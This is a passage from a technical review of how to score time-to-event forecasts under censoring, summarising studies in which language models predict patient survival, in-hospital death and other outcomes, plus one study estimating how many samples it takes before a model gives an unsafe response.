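Some users want a predicted time rather than a curve. The usual choice is the median, the time at which the survival curve crosses 50%. The simplest score is the average distance between the predicted and actual times. For censored cases, a common variant called hinge error counts a prediction as wrong only if it is earlier than the censoring time. Haider and colleagues warn that this favours models that predict very late times, because such predictions add no error on censored cases.

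One alternative gives each censored case an expected event time from the Kaplan-Meier curve, with less weight on cases censored early. When many cases are censored, this favours predictions close to the population average. Even the model with the best score may be of little use to a patient. On the largest cancer dataset, for example, the lowest average error was 44 months, while the longest follow-up was 84 months.

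Scoring is easier if observation stops at the same horizon for every case. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, study this situation at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood forecast might cover the next seven days. Their work also applies to forecasting questions that all run for the same length of time, but not to cases that drop out at different times.

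Their score for a whole curve, the threshold-weighted CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), adds up the Brier score at every time until the horizon τ:

score = ∫ (event by time s − F(s))² ds, from s = 0 to τ,

where "event by time s" is 1 or 0 and F(s) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by then. Dividing by τ gives the integrated Brier score, with no need for censoring weights because nobody drops out before τ.

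Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening at month 2 and a 50% chance at month 5, and the horizon is month 6. If the event happens at month 3, the squared error is 0.25 for each of the three months from month 2 to month 5, for a total of 0.75. If it hasn't happened by month 6, the last month adds an error of 1, for a total of 1.75.

Taggart and colleagues tested scoring methods, in which lower scores are better, on 10,000 simulated product failures. Three of their forecasters had the same information, but only one used it correctly. The other two predicted failures too early or too late.

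| Scoring method | Correct forecaster | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only products that failed by month 4 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| All products, up to month 6 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| All products, up to month 12 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |

Scoring only the products that had already failed made the early forecaster look best, which is the same bias that comes from dropping unresolved questions. The survival-CRPS, which Goldstein and colleagues used to train some of their models, also ranked the early forecaster first when observation stopped at month 2. It penalises probability placed after the horizon if the event happens before the horizon, but not if the event has yet to happen by then, so forecasters can improve their scores by predicting earlier times.

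The choice of horizon can change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. Up to month 6, the forecaster who predicted failures too late did better than the one who had less information but used it correctly (0.380 against 0.440, where lower is better). Up to month 12, the forecaster who predicted failures too late did worse (0.943 against 0.920).

An evaluator can also score medians and other quantiles at a fixed horizon by replacing any predicted or actual time after the horizon with the horizon itself, then applying the pinball loss described earlier for probes. Taggart and colleagues prove that no such fixed-horizon score exists for the mean. Suppose one forecast gives an event a 90% chance of happening at month 2 and a 10% chance of happening at month 20, so the mean is 3.8 months. A second forecast changes month 20 to month 40, which raises the mean to 5.8 months. Nothing observed in the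 first 12 months could distinguish the two forecasts.

The study used the score to compare two flood forecasting systems at eight places in an Australian river catchment. In over 81% of the periods, the river didn't reach the minor flood level within seven days, so discarding those periods would have removed most of the data. Over all periods, one system scored 3.29 hours and the other 3.74, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031).

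### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do the curves fit the event times as a whole? | D-calibration | Errors hidden by early censoring or small samples; curves that are the same for everyone |
| Do they fit within each group? | D-calibration within groups | Errors in groups too small to test |
| Is the average curve right? | Comparison with the Kaplan-Meier curve | Individual errors that cancel out |
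| Are the probabilities right at one date? | Calibration curve at that date | Errors at other dates |
| Who will have the event first? | Concordance index | Any error that leaves the order unchanged |
| How accurate are the curves over a period? | Integrated Brier score | Whether errors come from poor calibration or poor separation of cases |
| How accurate are curves or quantiles when all observation stops at one horizon? | Threshold-weighted scores | Everything after the horizon |

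## How well do language models predict outcomes that may be censored?

Language models can estimate how long cancer patients will live about as accurately as models trained on similar patients, at least for some cancers. Their survival curves are less reliable. In a test on two groups of patients, GPT-5.6 Sol's curves failed D-calibration for all five cancers in both groups, and it was worse than the model it was compared with at predicting which patients would die first.

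Only one of the studies below scores stated probabilities and hidden-state estimates on the same censored cases. The hidden-state estimates did better, but they had an advantage because the researchers trained them on the patients' outcomes, while they trained the stated probabilities to copy another model.

### Survival curves that a model writes

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned patients' records into short descriptions. For each patient, GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote 21 probabilities of still being alive, one for every six months from 0 to 10 years. The patients came from MSK-CHORD, a public research dataset, and Providence, a US network of 51 hospitals.

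The researchers gave the model no examples with known outcomes and compared it with a random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each cancer in each dataset, using 80% of the patients.

The table shows the average error, in years, in predicted survival time and the p-value of the D-calibration test. A p-value of 0.05 or more is a pass.

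| Cancer and dataset | Time error, GPT-5.6 Sol | Time error, forest | D-calibration, GPT-5.6 Sol | D-calibration, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 | 2.16 | <0.001 | 0.33 |
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 | 6.58 | <0.001 | 0.08 |
| Colorectal, Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 | <0.001 | 0.78 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower error for prostate cancer, but the two 95% intervals overlap, and 65% of those patients were alive when last seen, so most of the "actual" survival times are estimates from the Kaplan-Meier curve. The model also had the lower error for breast cancer in Providence, but only 16% of those patients had died. Pancreatic cancer in Providence is better evidence because 74% of the patients died during follow-up, and the model's error there was 6% higher than the forest's.

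GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower concordance index than the forest for every cancer in both datasets. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, the index was 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.82 for the forest. A model can predict survival times with a small average error and still rank patients poorly. Suppose half the patients live two years and half live four. Predicting three years for everyone gives an average error of one year and a concordance of 0.5, while predicting five years for the first group and seven for the second gives an average error of three years and a perfect ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol's integrated Brier score was also worse than the forest's for every cancer, though the difference was large only in MSK-CHORD.

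The paper is inconsistent about D-calibration. Its results section reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed for every cancer in both datasets, but its discussion describes the model as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence. The paper's table supports the results section, with p-values for the model of 0.01 for breast cancer in MSK-CHORD and below 0.001 in the other nine cases. The forest passed in six of the ten cases, including all five in MSK-CHORD.

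Large samples make D-calibration harder to pass, and some of the Providence test sets contain thousands of patients. But GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on the smallest test set, 622 patients with pancreatic cancer, where the forest passed.

The model's errors grew with time. Its average survival curve was closest to the Kaplan-Meier curve for the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, then tended to fall below it. If a predicted curve falls too fast, too many patients live longer than predicted, which overfills the lowest bins in D-calibration.

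Part of this calibration gap may arise because the forest, like a probe, was trained on labels. It learned from thousands of patients in the same dataset, while GPT-5.6 Sol had no such feedback. A correction like CiPOT, fitted to the same patients, could raise the late part of the curves but would do little to improve the model's weaker ranking.

### Stated and hidden-state estimates for the same patients

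*Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) presents a system that produces both kinds of estimate. The study used 8,902 cases from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection, with follow-up cut off at five years. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads a pathology report and basic facts such as the patient's age and cancer type.

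The system pools the model's hidden states and passes them to a small neural network that predicts survival. One version predicts the hazard in each of 30 time intervals, and another is a Cox model. Both are trained on observed and censored outcomes.

The same language model also writes a short explanation and a three-year survival probability. It learned these from a larger model with 32 billion parameters, not from the outcomes. To get a whole curve from one stated number p, Gögl and Yau assume a constant hazard:

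S(t) = p^(t/3).

A stated 70% at three years therefore becomes 89% at one year and 55% at five.

| Version | Concordance, hidden states | Concordance, stated | Integrated Brier, hidden states | Integrated Brier, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, interval hazards | 0.673 | 0.637 | 0.152 | 0.159 |
| Text only, Cox | 0.729 | 0.621 | 0.141 | 0.163 |
| All inputs, interval hazards | 0.765 | 0.626 | 0.138 | 0.164 |
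| All inputs, Cox | 0.773 | 0.575 | 0.126 | 0.165 |

The hidden-state estimates had better concordance and Brier scores than the stated probabilities in every version. The text-only rows are the fairer comparison, because with all inputs the survival network also receives gene-expression data, which can't inform the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities also had worse Brier scores than a simple survival network (0.149) that used only age, sex, race, tumour stage and cancer type.

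Even the text-only rows don't isolate the effect of reading hidden states. The researchers fine-tuned the language model on the outcomes, which changed its hidden states to suit the task, whereas a probe leaves them unchanged. The stated number also has to describe a whole curve, and its training targets were multiples of 5%.

The larger model's results suggest that stated probabilities can do much better than this. Although that model was not trained on these outcomes, its stated probabilities had a concordance of 0.746 and an integrated Brier score of 0.141, about as good as the small model's best text-only estimates from hidden states.

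Averaging the two curves, with weights chosen on separate patients, helped most in the text-only version with interval hazards, where it raised the concordance from 0.673 to 0.697 and lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.144. The stated numbers evidently added some information, as they did in Strong and colleagues' system for medical reports. Gögl and Yau describe their survival estimates as calibrated, but they report no D-calibration test or calibration curve.

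They also tried to correct the stated probabilities by dropping training texts that conflicted with the outcome, such as those that gave a survival probability above 50% for a patient who died within three years. This barely changed the stated probabilities' Brier score, which went from 0.164 to 0.167 in the interval-hazard version and from 0.165 to 0.164 in the Cox version.

### Training on cases with unknown outcomes

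A censored case has no known outcome for a language model to learn from. To get around this, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, first fitted a Cox model, which can handle censoring and estimates every patient's risk of having the event within a fixed time, even if the patient's outcome is unknown. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to write this risk as text, such as "0.2374".

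On new patients from a study of heart attacks, the language model had a concordance of 0.756, compared with 0.766 for the Cox model. Its calibration error, based on the slope of the calibration curve, was 0.071, compared with 0.058 for the Cox model, a difference well within the variation between runs. The language model did more clearly worse on a stricter measure of how well models rank patients, especially for patients who had the event.

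So even a small model can learn to write fairly well-calibrated risks, but this one can't be expected to beat the Cox model it copies. Kuo and colleagues also plotted its hidden states and found a smooth gradient from low to high risk. They coloured the plot by the risk that the language model itself wrote, so the gradient doesn't show whether the hidden states contain information that the written number lacks.

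*Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains on comparisons between patients. Suppose patient A has the event in year 5, B has it in year 10, and C was last seen without it in year 8. C has no label for whether the event happened by year 9. But A had the event before B did and before C was last seen, so the pairs A-B and A-C can both serve as training examples. Only the order of B and C is unknown.

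The LLMSurvival system compares each new patient with 50 reference patients. The patient's score is the share of comparisons in which the model predicts that the patient will have the event first. With Llama 3.1 8B, the system had a concordance of 0.776 for deaths in intensive care and 0.742 for bone fractures, compared with 0.753 and 0.737 for Cox models. The 95% intervals overlap in both cases.

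The intensive care figures may also be biased, because censoring was probably not independent of the risk of death. Patients were censored if they left intensive care alive, and doctors usually discharge patients because they are recovering.

An LLMSurvival score of 0.8 means that the model predicts the patient will have a fracture before 80% of the reference patients do. The score is not a probability of fracture, and the patient's risk could still be low, since only 859 of the 11,522 patients (7.5%) had a fracture during follow-up. Researchers could convert the score into a survival curve by fitting a Cox model with the score as its only input, then test the curve's calibration.

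### A hazard model that uses a language model's readings

*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) divides the task between a language model and conventional predictors. The data are business records from Atlassian, a software company, in which each case may succeed, fail or remain unresolved. A language model reads each document as it arrives and extracts a few facts. A small neural network summarises the sequence of documents, and a set of decision trees predicts what happens in each of seven time intervals.

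For each interval, the trees give a case that is still open three probabilities: success, failure and staying open. The chance of success by a given date adds up the intervals. If success has a 2% chance in the first interval, the case has a 95% chance of staying open, and success then has a 4% chance in the second, the total is

0.02 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 5.8%.

An unresolved case contributes to training only through its probability of staying open for as long as it did, so Wu doesn't have to count it as a failure or discard it.

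Wu reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the event, and recall is the share of events that are flagged. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC has a chance level equal to the share of cases with the event, which was 0.185 here. The full system scored 0.921 for predicting success, compared with 0.805 without its neural network.

Two of the inputs may reveal the outcome. Staff update one as a case nears its end, and the other is the language model's judgement of why the case is ending as it is. A version that used neither input, nor any other facts extracted by the language model, had an AUPRC of 0.833.

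The probabilities were poorly calibrated. In the fifth of ten groups sorted by predicted probability, the average prediction was 2%, but 9% of the cases succeeded. The choice of test cases could explain much of this gap. Wu computed the ranking scores mostly on resolved cases, which had a success rate of 18.5%, compared with 4.2% for all cases at 90 days. If the ten groups also consisted mainly of resolved cases, that selection alone would multiply success rates by about 4.4, enough to turn 2% into 9%.

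Wu also tried isotonic regression, fitted to data from an earlier period, and considers it a failure because the AUPRC fell by 0.009. But AUPRC, like AUROC, depends only on how the cases are ranked, so the drop doesn't show whether the probabilities became more or less accurate.

### Outcomes within a fixed window

Researchers can avoid censoring by choosing an outcome they will know for every case, such as whether a patient dies before leaving hospital. In *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), language models estimate the risk of dying in hospital from measurements taken in intensive care. For one dataset, they instead estimate the risk that sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will begin within six hours.

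Jang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with the share of sampled answers that predicted death. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, sampling had a higher AUPRC than stated probabilities only with about 30 answers per patient. The table shows results on one of the mortality datasets.

| Source of the probability | AUROC | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, stated | 0.766 | 0.310 | 0.244 | 0.174 |
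| gpt-oss-120b, ten sampled answers | 0.760 | 0.288 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| TRIAGE | 0.867 | 0.541 | 0.032 | 0.077 |

The first two rows come from separate parts of the study, so small differences between them may not mean much. Both methods were badly calibrated and gave coarse probabilities. Ten sampled answers allow only 11 different values. When gpt-oss-120b stated a probability without reasoning first, seven values made up 75% of its estimates.

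The researchers trained TRIAGE, a 4-billion-parameter model, on patients with known outcomes. It writes the evidence for survival and for death separately, then immediately gives its answer, and the risk is the token probability of that answer. This format addresses a problem with ordinary reasoning, which often ended in a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die" that the next token mostly repeated. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b gave every patient's predicted outcome a token probability of at least 0.9998.

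Training on labelled patients probably accounts for most of TRIAGE's better calibration, since a version that had learned the format but skipped the final stage of training still had an ECE of 0.214.

About 4% of the patients in the sepsis dataset developed sepsis, so always stating 4% would give a Brier score of about 0.039. TRIAGE scored only slightly better, at 0.035. GPT-5.1's stated probabilities scored worse, at 0.084, more than twice the score from always stating 4%.

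Cui, Swingle and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings*, compare prompting with a method close to probing. They studied 256 patients with brain injuries, 58 of whom later developed epilepsy. They ran each patient's record through a small medical language model with fixed weights and averaged its final-layer hidden states. Decision trees trained on these averages had an AUROC of 0.888. When the researchers asked chat models for probabilities, the AUROC ranged from 0.589 for GPT-5.2 to 0.871 for Gemini 3 Fast.

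The hidden states came from a different model, so the comparison doesn't show that these chat models' hidden states contain more information than their answers. The decision trees were also trained on labelled patients, and they did just as well (0.891) when trained on the ordinary clinical variables without any language model.

Cui and colleagues did not measure calibration. They also excluded patients whose epilepsy status was missing or unclear, which could make epilepsy look more common than it is.

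### Time until an unsafe response

Censoring also arises when researchers study a model's own behaviour. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) counts how many responses a model gives to a prompt before an automatic checker labels one unsafe. If each response has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe and researchers sample only ten, then about 99% of the time none will be unsafe and the count will be censored at ten.

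They predict a lower bound for each prompt on how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. The bound is set so that it holds for, say, 90% of new prompts. If responses are independent and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the ideal bound is 106, because there is a 90% chance that the first 105 responses are all safe.

The researchers calibrate the bounds using weights based on the probability of sampling enough responses to check the bound, similar to the weights in the censored Brier score. Here they know those probabilities exactly because they set the limit on samples for each prompt before seeing any responses. This also ensures that censoring is independent of the outcome, given the prompt, so they don't have to assume it.

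The guarantee applies to prompts on average, so the bounds could be too high for one type of prompt and too low for another. It also weakens when the weights are large. With 10,000 calibration prompts and weights of up to 10, the formula subtracts about 22 percentage points at 90% certainty, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 68%. A valid bound can also be useless. For example, a bound of 1 is always correct because no response comes before the first.

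### A direct test of stated and probed curves

None of these studies compares a model's stated survival curves with those of a probe on the same unchanged model. Gögl and Yau come closest, but they fine-tuned the model, gave only one of the two methods the patients' outcomes, and did not test calibration separately.

To make this comparison, researchers could have an open model read a patient's record and write survival probabilities at fixed times, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The probe would use the hidden state just before the first of these numbers, after checking that the model hadn't already drafted any. It would predict the hazard in each interval k:

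log-odds of the hazard = w·h + bₖ,

where h is the hidden state, w holds the weights and bₖ is a separate constant for each interval. A patient counts in the training loss for every interval they complete and for the one in which they die. Someone censored after three years still provides three years of evidence.

The stated curve should get the same labels. If the model states 80% survival at one year and 60% at two, the implied hazard for the second year is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%. The researchers would rescale these stated hazards with

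log-odds of the hazard = c × log-odds of the stated hazard + bₖ.

The constants bₖ give a method the balance property in every interval. If the probe had these constants and the other methods did not, the probe's average curve would be nearly right whatever the hidden states contained.

The comparison would also need a survival model that uses only the text of the record, a model that uses both the stated hazards and the hidden state, and the Kaplan-Meier curve. Researchers should report D-calibration, calibration curves at several dates, the integrated Brier score and concordance, on new patients and patients from another hospital. If the rescaled stated curves matched the probe's, labels would explain the probe's advantage. If the model with both inputs did clearly better than the rescaled stated curves and the text-only model, the hidden states would contain information that the stated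 numbers and the text of the record lack.

Patients with pancreatic cancer would suit the test, because most die during follow-up. The researchers could take patients whose time of death is known and hide some of the outcomes, either at random or more often for sicker patients. They could then check whether the better method still scores better when those outcomes are censored.

Unsafe responses would allow an even stricter test. Researchers can observe a patient's survival time only once, but they can sample the same prompt thousands of times and measure how many responses it usually takes to get an unsafe one. They could then compare a model's stated curve and a probe's curve for that prompt with the measured distribution, without pooling different cases.
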